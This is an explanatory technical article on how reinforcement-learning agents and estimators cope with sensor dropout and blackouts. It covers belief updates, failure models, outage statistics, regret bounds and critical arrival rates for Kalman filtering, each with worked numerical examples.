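# How reinforcement-learning agents cope with sensor dropout and partial observability

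## Partial observability and belief

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step, the agent receives sensor readings and picks an action. Its surroundings, the environment, then change and yield a reward, which may be zero or negative. The sensor readings at each step are called the observation, and the true condition of the environment is called the state. Much of the theory assumes that the two are the same, but in a robot they rarely are, because a camera shows only one side of an object, and sensors and radio links fail for a time.

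Partial observability means that the current observation does not determine the state. One cause is sensor dropout, the loss of some or all sensor readings at some time steps. (This is unrelated to dropout in neural-network training, which switches off random units.) A blackout is the extreme case, a run of time steps in which the agent receives no usable observation. The general theory of partial observability predates deep learning by decades and already covers blackouts.

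### Markov decision processes

The theory starts from an agent with perfect sensors. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking a in s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing earlier states would not improve the forecast.

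A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward that the agent collects, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kaelbling and colleagues offer a way to read the discount: the sum equals the expected total reward of a run that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, such a run lasts 100 steps on average. The value of a state under a policy π is the expected return from that state onwards, and it satisfies a recursion in which today's reward is added to the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

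V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′), summed over all s′.

Every such process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal from every starting state and depends only on the current state. An agent with perfect sensors therefore does not need memory to act optimally.

### Why the last observation does not suffice

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps all of this and adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O. The function gives the probability O(s′, a, o) that the agent receives observation o after action a has brought it to state s′. Rewards still depend on the true state, but the agent observes only o. The same definition covers sensor dropout. *Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) adds one symbol for "missing" to the possible values of each state feature, so that every reading is either exactly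 right or absent.

A memoryless policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. A memoryless robot acts the same way in all of them, even if the goal is to the left in one and to the right in another. Choosing actions partly at random helps a little, because a deterministic policy easily traps the robot in a loop. But Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman point out in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that even the best policy that treats observations as states can perform arbitrarily badly. In the extreme case, a sensor blackout, every state produces the same empty observation, so a memoryless policy can only repeat one fixed action or sample from one fixed probability distribution over actions until the blackout ends.

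In principle, an agent can recover a Markov decision process by treating its history, the full list of observations and actions so far, as its state. However, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls this approach infeasible because the history never stops growing, and *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) notes that the space of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of steps.

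*Intermittently Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chen and Liew, 2023) studies a case close to a clean blackout, in which a remote sensor measures the state exactly and a radio link delivers each measurement with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The agent needs to remember only the last state it received and the list of actions it has taken since. Even this shortened record becomes unwieldy. With four available actions, ten missed measurements in a row allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, different lists for each last state.

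The belief state replaces the list with a fixed-size set of numbers, the probability distribution over states given everything the agent has observed and done. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has the correct belief, no further detail of the past would tell it more about the present state or raise its expected reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that, for finite sets of states, actions and observations and bounded rewards, the best value attainable from a belief equals the best attainable from the history behind it.

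Planning over beliefs therefore loses nothing, but it is still hard. Beliefs form a continuum even when there are only a few states. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), exact planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard for a finite number of steps (no fast general method is known) and undecidable for an infinite number.

An agent that stores only the most probable state loses track of how uncertain it is, and can act badly as a result. Cassandra and colleagues solve a problem in which an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. The agent can listen for a small penalty, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After one growl from the left, the tiger is most probably on the left, so an agent that stored only this conclusion would open the right-hand door. The optimal policy listens again, because a 15% chance of the tiger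 is too high.

### The belief update

At each time step, the agent can update its belief in two steps from the previous belief b, the action a it has just taken and the new observation o. It need not recompute the belief from the whole history.

The prediction step pushes the old belief through the transition function. The predicted probability of each state s′ adds up all the ways of getting there:

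p(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summed over all s.

The correction step weighs each prediction by how well the state accounts for the observation, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) p(s′) / N,

where N is the sum of O(s′, a, o) p(s′) over all s′. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence.

When an observation is missing and the loss is equally likely in every state, O(s′, a, missing) is the same for all s′. It therefore cancels between each numerator and N, leaving b′(s′) = p(s′). The agent's new belief is its prediction, with no observation to correct it. Similarly, in Chen and Liew's model, the belief after a failed delivery is the old belief multiplied by the transition matrix of the chosen action, while a successful delivery puts the whole belief on a single state.

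For example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a long corridor, with a belief that assigns probability 1 to that cell. Each command to move right moves it one cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. Its sensors then fail, and it issues the command three times.

| Blind steps | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0 |
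| 3 | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.384 | 0.512 |

Each entry comes from the row above it. The robot can be in cell 2 after three steps because it was in cell 1 and moved (0.32 × 0.8 = 0.256) or because it was in cell 2 and got stuck (0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128). The total probability is 0.384.

If the blackout continues, the belief keeps spreading. The most likely cell has about 30% of the probability after 10 blind steps and about 22% after 20. The decline slows because the distribution's standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of blind steps, n. It is 0.4√n cells, or roughly 1.3 cells after 10 steps, 1.8 after 20 and 4 after 100.

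Suppose instead that a door detector starts working again after the third step. The only door is at cell 2, and the detector signals a door with probability 0.9 when the robot is beside it and 0.1 when it is not. If it signals a door, the weights become 0.9 × 0.384 for cell 2 and 0.1 times the old figure for each of the others. After rescaling, cell 2 holds 85% of the belief and cell 3 about 13%. One imperfect reading has removed most of the uncertainty that built up over three blind steps. An exact position reading would remove all of it, however long the blackout, but would not change where the robot had moved in the meantime.

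Blind steps can also narrow the belief. If the corridor ended in a wall at cell 5, ten commands to move right would leave the robot in that last cell with probability 0.994, and it would be surer of its position than after one step. Cassandra and colleagues note more generally that some actions in some situations reduce uncertainty and others increase it. How fast the agent loses knowledge during a blackout therefore depends on the environment and the agent's actions, as well as on the number of steps.

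A working sensor that detects nothing still gives the agent information, but software can easily confuse such a reading with a missing one. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells with the goal in the third. The agent can tell only whether it is at the goal, its moves go the wrong way one time in ten, and it starts with equal belief in the three other cells. It moves east and does not detect the goal. Its belief becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450, because a working detector would have registered the goal if the agent were in the third cell. If the detector had failed, the agent would have had only the prediction step, which gives 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 and makes the goal the most likely position. An agent that receives a zero in both cases cannot tell which of these beliefs to hold.

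Wendland and colleagues prove that the probabilities of losing a reading cancel from the Bayesian belief update whenever they depend only on what the agent can still read at that step. A loosely attached thermometer meets this condition, but one that tends to fail at high temperatures does not, because its failure is evidence of heat. In one of their examples, a reading goes missing half the time when the hidden value is x and 90% of the time when it is y. An agent that thought the two values equally likely should raise its belief in y from 0.5 to 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, when the reading is missing. Even when the probabilities cancel from the update, the agent still needs them to plan, since the best action now may depend on how likely the next reading is to arrive.

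### The algorithms and robots in later experiments

Everything above assumes that the agent is given T and O. In most published experiments on sensor dropout, the agents have neither and learn from experience with neural networks. Exact beliefs take too much computation for these agents, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so any memory they have is a learned summary of the history.

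Three learning algorithms recur. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN (deep Q-network) on seven video games. DQN trains a network to estimate the return that would follow each available action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts the policy directly toward higher return and removes the incentive to move it far from the previous version in one update. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns continuous actions such as motor torques from stored past experience, and maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random.

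None of them computes a belief. In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues used a plain network with two hidden layers and no memory, so their policy was memoryless in the sense above.

Researchers usually simulate the robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies. The standard set includes a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". According to the Farama Foundation's reference page *Hopper*, the hopper agent sets three torques, at the thigh, leg and foot joints, and receives 11 readings, made up of five positions and angles followed by six velocities. It earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, minus a small penalty for large torques. By default, an episode ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds each. A blackout of 20 steps therefore lasts 0.16 seconds, and a full episode lasts 8 seconds.

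### Never measured, and sometimes lost

The hopper's 11 readings omit its horizontal position. According to the documentation of Gym, an older collection of the same tasks, such omissions are common in the MuJoCo set, and the algorithm must infer the hidden values indirectly. Mnih and colleagues observe that a single Atari screen does not reveal the full situation either, and they feed the network the last four frames together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) records that the later version of DQN, which played 49 games, also took four consecutive frames.

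If the agent never measures a quantity, that quantity is missing at every step in both training and use, so the agent can often learn a fixed way to calculate it. For example, if the designer removed the hopper's velocities, two successive height readings of 1.250 and 1.246 metres, taken 0.008 seconds apart, would still show that the torso was falling at about half a metre per second.

Sensor dropout concerns quantities that the agent normally does measure. A policy trained with them comes to rely on them, but they can disappear unpredictably, singly or together, depending on how the sensor fails. The fixed calculation also fails because it needs neighbouring readings. If one of the two heights is missing, the subtraction can't be done, and an agent that looks at the last four frames has no information left after four blank ones. Wendland and colleagues separate dropout from permanently hidden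 quantities in their formal model, where the category of features that are never observed is empty by construction. Experiments often don't make this separation, and good results with permanently hidden velocities don't show that a method can cope with a temporary loss of readings.

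## The ways in which a sensor can fail

A robot can lose one sensor or all of them, for a single step or permanently. Its software may mark the gap, fill it with a zero, or pass on a wrong number without warning. The term "sensor dropout" covers all of these cases, although the agent has to handle them in very different ways.

### One sensor or all of them

A mask records which readings reach the agent. For an agent with d readings, the mask at time step t is a list of d zeros and ones,

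m(t) = (m₁(t), m₂(t), …, m_d(t)),

in which mᵢ(t) is 1 if reading i arrives and 0 if it does not.

When one sensor fails, only its own entries in the agent's observation turn to 0. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Peri, Pandit and colleagues describe such a case on Cassie, a two-legged robot whose left-shin sensor breaks while the others keep working. Switching the robot off is unsafe because it topples over.

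The remaining sensors can sometimes make up for a failed one. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) studies traffic lights that respond to the number of cars waiting in each lane. It lists bad weather, blocked cameras, communication failures and poor maintenance among the reasons detectors fail. The controller uses only the longest queue among the lanes that get a green light together, so a missing count changes its input only if that lane had the longest queue.

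In a blackout, every entry of the mask is 0 for several steps in a row. This can happen when a robot sends its readings by radio to a remote computer and the link fails, even though every sensor still works.

A radio link usually recovers, but a broken joint encoder (the sensor that measures a joint's angle) stays broken until someone repairs it. A permanent fault leaves the agent time to retrain. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, by Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024), simulated robots kept learning after a fault and regained near-normal performance within minutes in tasks with few variables and within days in tasks with many. A half-second blackout is too short for retraining, and the agent has no readings to learn from while it lasts.

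### What the agent receives instead

A neural network with a fixed number of inputs needs a number for each one, so something has to replace a missing reading. Suppose a hopper leans forward another 0.02 radians at each step, and its torso-angle sensor fails at step 3. The agent might then receive any of the following.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True angle | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
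| Zero | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen at the last value | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Delayed by two steps | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Corrupted by an offset of −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) states that sensors in real systems frequently freeze, or drop out and leave a default value. In its simulations, both faults substantially reduced the agents' final performance. A frozen value is harder to spot than a sudden zero because it was correct a moment ago, but its error grows if the robot keeps moving.

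*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes delayed readings from lost ones. With a delay of d steps, the agent receives the state of step t at step t + d, so its information is exact but old. A lost reading never arrives, so the agent cannot fill in that part of its history later. A new reading still arrives at every step if the delay is constant, but if the delay varies, some steps bring nothing new, and a long wait has the same immediate effect as a blackout.

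A corrupted reading arrives on time but is wrong. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes a robot-arm testbed that can inject such errors. It physically shifts a joint by a set amount without changing the joint's reported position, as if the arm had slipped out of calibration. The error carries through to the end of the arm, so a probe sent to a point on the ground may never touch it. A mask can't describe this fault, because the reading arrives and its mask entry is therefore 1. Wendland and colleagues' model also excludes it, since every reading in that model is either exactly right or absent.

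### Why a zero needs a flag

The simplest way to simulate a lost reading is to multiply it by its mask entry. The agent then receives

oᵢ(t) = mᵢ(t) xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is the value that a working sensor would have reported. The product is 0 when the reading is missing, but it is also 0 when the sensor works and the true value happens to be 0. For the hopper's torso, an angle of 0 means upright. If the other readings are the same, a hopper that leans by 0.14 radians with a failed sensor gives the agent exactly the same input as an upright hopper with a working one. A memoryless policy must treat the two alike.

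The same ambiguity occurs in the experiments in *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where a damaged joint locks at a random angle while its sensor returns 0 by default.

A missing-data flag removes the ambiguity by giving the agent the mask as an extra input. A true zero becomes (0, 1), and a missing reading becomes (0, 0). *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) adds such flags to its simulated robots' readings after normalising each reading, shifting and rescaling it so that its average is about 0. Normalisation makes the flag more important. A standing hopper can't have a height of 0 metres, so an agent could learn to recognise a raw zero as a fault, but after normalisation a zero means average height.

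The flag does not restore the reading, and it can be set only after something detects the loss. Detection is easy with a radio link, because a message is due at every step and none arrives, so Chen and colleagues assume that the agent is notified of each missing observation. A frozen or miscalibrated encoder keeps sending plausible numbers, so a separate check has to find the fault. Peri and colleagues assume that the fault has already been found.

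### Random, local and deliberate loss

Wendland and colleagues borrow three categories from statistics to describe what a loss depends on. Readings are "missing completely at random" if the probability of losing them is the same in every state, as with the loose thermometer. They are, confusingly, "missing at random" if that probability depends only on values the agent can still read. For example, a patient's recorded temperature might affect whether anyone measures their heart rate. All other loss is "missing not at random".

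The category of failure determines whether losing a sensor gives the robot new information about where it is. Suppose a robot's camera always fails in a dark corridor and fails in 1% of steps elsewhere. If the robot assigns a 10% probability to being in the corridor and the image then goes black, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92%. If a second sensor already gave the robot's exact position, the image would be missing at random and its loss would add no information.

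The robot can also avoid or shorten a loss that is tied to a place, by taking another route or crossing the corridor faster. If the corridor is 20 cells long and the robot averages 0.8 cells per step, it will have no images for about 25 steps. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues exclude such cases from their theoretical analysis by assuming that the mask is independent of the state.

A designer who does not know the loss probabilities may have to learn them from recorded data. Wendland and colleagues guarantee that this works for readings missing completely at random and for restricted versions of the other two categories. Their guarantee does not cover a sensor whose failures depend on the value it measures.

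Finally, an adversary may choose which observations are lost so as to do as much harm as possible, for instance by jamming a drone's radio link just as the drone lands. Such an attack may do serious harm even if the average loss rate is tiny.

### How long an outage lasts

Engineers often model a lossy radio link as a Markov chain with two states, working and failed. At each step, a working link fails with probability f and a failed one recovers with probability r. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, use this model because losses on real links tend to cluster in time. The same chain can describe a single sensor.

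Two quantities follow from f and r. The first is availability, A, the long-run share of steps at which the sensor works. In the long run, failures and recoveries must be equally frequent, so Af = (1 − A)r, which gives

A = r/(f + r).

The second is the mean outage length. An outage lasts exactly k steps if the sensor fails to recover k − 1 times and then recovers, which has probability (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹r. The mean of this distribution is 1/r. By the same argument, the sensor works for 1/f steps on average between outages.

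Availability depends on the ratio of f to r, while the outage length depends on r alone. Sensors with the same availability can therefore fail in completely different ways:

| f | r | Availability | Mean outage (steps) | Mean working period (steps) | Outages of 10 steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 62% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1 in a billion |
| 0.38 | 0.62 | 62% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1 in 6,000 |
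| 0.01 | 0.0163 | 62% | 61 | 100 | 86% |

Each hopper step lasts 8 milliseconds, so the mean outage lasts about 9 milliseconds in the first row and half a second in the last.

In the middle row, losses are independent, so the chance of a missing reading is 38% at every step regardless of what happened before. Losses are independent whenever f + r = 1. When the sum is below 1, failures cluster into longer outages than independent loss would produce, and when it is above 1, outages are shorter.

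The first row gives the values Vogt-Lowell and colleagues use for groups of sensors. They describe the failures as persistent over time, but at these settings a failed group has a 90% chance of working at the next step, while a working group has only a 45% chance. Outages are therefore shorter than they would be if failures occurred independently at each step with the same overall frequency.

The chain assumes that the chance of recovery stays at r however long the outage has lasted, so the expected remaining wait never changes. That is wrong for the dark corridor, where every step forward brings the exit closer. A permanent fault can be modelled only by setting r = 0. *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013), which studies lost data packets, uses two richer models. One adds isolated losses while the link is in its working state. The other has more than two states, so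 burst lengths follow a different distribution.

### Sensors that fail together

Sensors often share a power line or a bus, the cable that carries their data. If it fails, they all go silent at once. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues model this with two layers of chains, one for each sensor and one for each group of sensors that share a line. A reading arrives only if both the sensor and its group are working. If the two chains are independent, the availabilities multiply:

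A = A(sensor) × A(group).

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues give individual sensors f = 0.01 and r = 0.9, which makes their availability 98.9%. The availability of the sensor groups is 62.1%. With both layers included, each reading arrives at about 61% of steps, but the average outage lasts only 1.13 steps. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues call their rounded figure of 60% an "effective recovery rate", but it is an availability.

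When sensors share a cable, all their readings go missing at once far more often, even if each sensor's availability stays the same. Suppose each of the hopper's 11 readings is available 62% of the time. If they fail independently, all 11 are missing at about one step in 42,000. If they all depend on one cable and fail only when it does, all 11 are missing at 38% of steps.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues divide the readings into three groups. If the groups fail independently, all three are down at about 5% of steps. Such a blackout continues to a second step only if none of the three recovers, which has a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so almost every blackout in this setup lasts a single step.

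### Dropout rate and outage length

When a link loses each observation independently, long gaps are uncommon even at a dropout rate of 50%. At that rate, the mean gap is only two steps. The probability that a given step begins a run of ten missing observations is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. For a run of 20, it is about one in a million. Fewer than four in ten episodes of 1,000 steps contain a run of ten.

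Dropping each reading separately makes blackouts rarer still. With 11 independent readings, each dropped 50% of the time, all of them are missing at one step in 2,048 on average. The chance that a given step starts a run of ten such steps is about one in 10³³. An agent trained this way will almost never encounter a blackout of that length, even though it misses half its readings on average.

A higher availability can even go with a worse result. Wu and colleagues study the Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating the state of a linear system from noisy readings. Suppose the estimation error grows by a factor of λ at each step without a reading. After k such steps the squared error has grown by λ²ᵏ, while the chance that an outage lasts that long shrinks in proportion to (1 − r)ᵏ. The average squared error can stay bounded only if the second effect wins, which requires

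λ²(1 − r) < 1.

The failure probability f does not appear in this condition.

In one example, where λ is 1.3 and r is 0.65, Wu and colleagues show that the average error stays bounded even if f is 0.99 and only 40% of readings arrive. If r were 0.4 and f were 0.01, nearly 98% of readings would arrive, but λ²(1 − r) would be 1.014 and the average squared error would grow without limit. Long outages would be rare, but the error would grow so fast during them that they would dominate the average.

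To describe a blackout, an experimenter has to state the dropout rate, how long the outages last and which sensors fail together. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* varies the probability of a fault and its length in steps separately. *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* also varies the point in the task at which the observations stop, because half a second without sensors may be harmless while a robot stands still but disastrous in the middle of a jump.

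## What a blackout costs even the best possible agent

An agent that loses its sensors usually earns less. Some of the loss is inevitable, because the missing readings would have let it choose better actions. The rest comes from poor use of what it still knows. Let V(full) be the best expected return when every reading arrives, V(gaps) the best return that any policy can reach when readings go missing, and V(π) the return of the agent's actual policy π under the same losses. Then

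V(full) − V(π) = [V(full) − V(gaps)] + [V(gaps) − V(π)].

No method can reduce the loss V(full) − V(gaps), but better memory, training or planning can shrink the remaining loss, V(gaps) − V(π).

A small control problem shows how far apart the two can be. A controller has to hold a quantity x near 0. At each step x changes to

x′ = ax + u + w,

where u is the controller's command and w is a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1. Let a be 1.2, so that any deviation grows by 20% per step unless a command cancels it. The sensors report x = 5 and then fail for ten steps, before the controller has acted on the reading.

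If the sensors had kept working, the controller could have cancelled the deviation at every step, leaving only the latest disturbance and an average squared distance from 0 of 1. Without sensors, the best controller sends u = −6 once to cancel the known deviation, then sends 0. The disturbances it can't measure accumulate and grow, and after ten steps the average squared distance is 85. A controller that sends 0 from the moment the sensors fail also lets the original deviation grow from 5 to 31, which raises the average to 1,043. That is 1,042 more than with working sensors, and only 84 of the increase is unavoidable.

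### Fewer readings, less reward

Chen and Liew analyse the unavoidable loss for the radio link described earlier, which delivers each reading with probability ρ. Because the agent's belief depends only on the last state received and the actions taken since, the problem is simple enough to prove general results.

Chen and Liew prove that the best attainable return never falls as ρ rises. An agent that receives 90% of readings can discard a third of them at random and act exactly like an agent that receives 60%, so it can earn at least as much. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013) uses the same argument for estimation errors. Chen and Liew also show that a policy planned for one value of ρ earns at least as much when ρ turns out to be higher. A designer who is unsure of ρ can therefore plan for a pessimistic value and treat the resulting return as a guaranteed minimum.

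One experiment compared a near-optimal policy with one that plans through only two missed readings in a row, using a test problem with nine states and four actions. After the second miss, the limited policy repeats its last action until a reading arrives. The returns are averages over 20,000 simulated runs.

| Reception probability ρ | Near-optimal policy | Policy that plans through two misses |
|---|---|---|
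| 0.9 | 368 | 366 |
| 0.8 | 318 | 310 |
| 0.6 | 215 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 155 |

When ρ drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the near-optimal return falls by 193. The limited policy loses another 20 because it plans only a short way ahead. Almost all of the loss is therefore unavoidable in this problem. At ρ = 0.9 the limited policy loses almost nothing, because only one reading in a hundred begins a run of two misses.

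Chen and Liew also bound the unavoidable loss from above. Their bound rests on the price of a single missed reading. Suppose the agent holds a belief τ. If it learns the true state before it acts, it can choose a different action for each state, and its average return is J(τ). If it has to choose one action from the belief alone and receives every reading after that, its return is φ(τ). The price is

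c(τ) = J(τ) − φ(τ),

which is never negative. For example, if two states are equally likely, each calls for a different action, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0, and nothing later depends on the choice, then c(τ) is 1/2.

At each step the agent misses a reading with probability 1 − ρ and then pays this price. The bound is the expected sum of these payments, discounted like any other reward. If the price never exceeds c_max, this gives

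V(full) − V(gaps) ≤ γ(1 − ρ)c_max / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.9 and c_max = 1/2, the loss is at most about 5. For scale, an agent that earned 1 at every step would have a return of 100.

The bound can be well above the true loss because Chen and Liew derive it from a policy that always acts as if the next reading were certain to arrive. That policy never prepares for a gap, whereas the optimal policy may, for instance by moving to a safe place first.

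### What learning can recover

The controllers and policies in these examples had a correct model of the environment. Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from Liew's co-author) ask how quickly an agent can learn to act well without such a model when some of its readings never arrive. They assume that readings are lost independently of each other and of the state, that each arrives with probability at least ρ₀, and that the agent knows when one is missing. When a message is lost, the agent receives neither the state nor the reward.

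The agent plays K episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions (A was the availability in the previous section). Its regret is the reward it has missed while learning:

Regret(K) = Σ [V(gaps) − V(πₖ)], summed over episodes k = 1 to K,

where πₖ is the policy it follows in episode k. Regret is thus the avoidable loss, added up over all the episodes.

Chen and colleagues give a learning algorithm whose regret, when ρ₀ is small, is at most of the order of

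(1/ρ₀²) √(H³S²AK),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Because K is under the square root, the average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√K, and four times as many episodes halve it. The factor ρ₀² is the probability of receiving two states in a row. The agent needs such pairs to learn where its actions lead, so a lossy link slows learning down. By their formula, the factor in front of the root is 4 when half of the readings arrive and 100 when a tenth of them do.

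The regret of a second algorithm depends less heavily on the number of states. After enough episodes, it is of the order of H⁴√(SAK), provided that ρ₀ is somewhat above 1 − 1/A. With five actions, more than 80% of readings must arrive. The condition arises because each further missed reading multiplies the number of action lists the agent may have to learn about by A, and multiplies the chance of a gap that long by 1 − ρ₀. If A(1 − ρ₀) is below 1, long gaps are too rare to matter. An environment that regularly produces long blackouts violates both this condition and the assumption, used in both results, that readings are lost independently.

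For delayed readings, where D is the longest delay plus one, the regret is at most of the order of

min(H, D)^(5/2) √(H³SAK).

With no delay, D is 1 and the expression reduces to the best order that any algorithm can achieve with full observation. Delay therefore leaves the dependence on states, actions and episodes unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that some slowdown in learning is inevitable, because for every algorithm there is an environment with a constant delay D in which the expected regret is at least of the order of H√(DSAK).

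These results about learning are encouraging, but they give no information about V(full) − V(gaps). An agent's regret per episode can fall to zero while its return stays far below that of an agent with working sensors, because regret compares the agent only with the best policy under the same sensor dropout.

### When one more step of delay matters

Chen and colleagues construct an environment with two states and two actions in which this happens. The starting state is random and does not change until after step d + 1. The agent can earn a reward only at step d + 1, when it receives 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise.

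With a delay of d steps, the agent learns the starting state at exactly step d + 1, just in time to pick the matching action, so it always earns 1. With a delay of d + 1 steps, this information arrives one step too late, so the agent has to guess and earns 1/2 on average whatever it does. Its regret is still zero from the first episode, because no policy can do better under this delay, even though its average reward is halved.

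A blackout at the start of the episode has the same effect. The agent loses nothing if the blackout ends in time for the first reading to arrive at step d + 1. If it lasts one step longer, the agent loses half the reward, and any further steps don't add to the loss, because the loss depends on whether the blackout covers the moment of decision.

Chen and colleagues also give a general bound on the loss from delay. For each step it contains the term

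E[max r(s, a)] − max E[r(s, a)],

where each maximum is over the actions a and each average is over the states s in the agent's belief. An agent that knows the state can pick the best action in each case, while one that has only a belief must pick a single action for all cases. In a choice between two states with rewards of 1 and 0, as above, the term is 0.5 when the belief is evenly split and 0.1 when it is 90% on one state. It is 0 if the same action is best in both states, however uncertain the agent may be.

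The other part of the bound measures how differently the delayed and undelayed agents move through the environment, because a wrong action can also lead the agent to a worse state. If every action has only one possible outcome, the delayed agent can work out its present state from an earlier state and the actions it has taken since, and both parts are zero.

Their simulation supports the theory less well than it seems to. The agent moved along a chain of 20 states and earned reward in the two middle states. The reported loss rose from 0.002 per ten-step episode at the shortest delay to 0.21 at the longest. When actions failed more often, the loss rose from 0.007 to 0.33. As they describe the chain, however, one action always pushes the agent toward the middle from either side, so an agent could repeat that action without observing its state and lose nothing. The reported losses must have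 another source, possibly the random actions that precede each delayed episode.

### Stable and unstable systems

Control engineers study the unavoidable loss through the error of the best possible estimate. In the control problem at the start of this section, the command u shifts the true value and the estimate by the same amount, so it has no effect on the error. If the controller knows x exactly when the sensors fail, the variance of its error after n blind steps is

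1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ = (a²ⁿ − 1)/(a² − 1).

Each term is the contribution of one disturbance, which has grown or shrunk since it occurred. When a is 1, the sum is n.

| Blind steps | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10 | 85 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 20 | 3,300 |

With a = 0.8, the system is stable, like a room that drifts back toward the outdoor temperature. Old disturbances die away, and the variance never exceeds 2.8, even in a permanent blackout. With a = 1.2, the system is unstable, like a pole balanced on its end, and each extra blind step adds more variance than the one before.

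Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, ask how many readings an estimator needs in the long run. They adapt the Kalman filter to treat a lost reading as one with infinite noise, so the filter ignores it and keeps its prediction, as the belief update does.

When losses are independent, they find a critical arrival rate. For a single unstable quantity, the average squared error stays finite only if

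ρ > 1 − 1/a².

This is the independent-loss case of the condition λ²(1 − r) < 1 from the previous section, with λ written as a and r equal to ρ. For a = 1.2, at least 31% of readings must arrive, and for a = 2, at least 75%. One of Sinopoli and colleagues' examples has a growth factor of 1.25 and a critical rate of 36%. In simulation, the error in that example grew dramatically when 30% of readings arrived, but not when 40% did.

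Real robots have many linked quantities, so applying the formula to the fastest-growing one gives a lower bound on the critical rate. The bound equals the true rate if only one component of the system is unstable, or if the sensors' readings at a single moment determine the whole state. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, later calculated the exact rate for a much wider class of systems.

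*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the critical rate depends on how error is measured. If the absolute error replaces the squared error, each missed reading multiplies it by a instead of a², and the critical rate drops to 1 − 1/a, or 20% in Sinopoli and colleagues' example. With 30% of readings arriving in that system, the average absolute error would be finite and the average squared error infinite. An agent below the critical rate is not necessarily lost, because the error settles into a stable long-run distribution on both sides of the threshold. Below it, the estimate may be good most of the time, but rare long gaps produce errors so large that the average has no limit.

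A robot that falls over loses a finite amount of reward, however large its estimation error. The critical rate therefore doesn't measure how much return an agent will lose.

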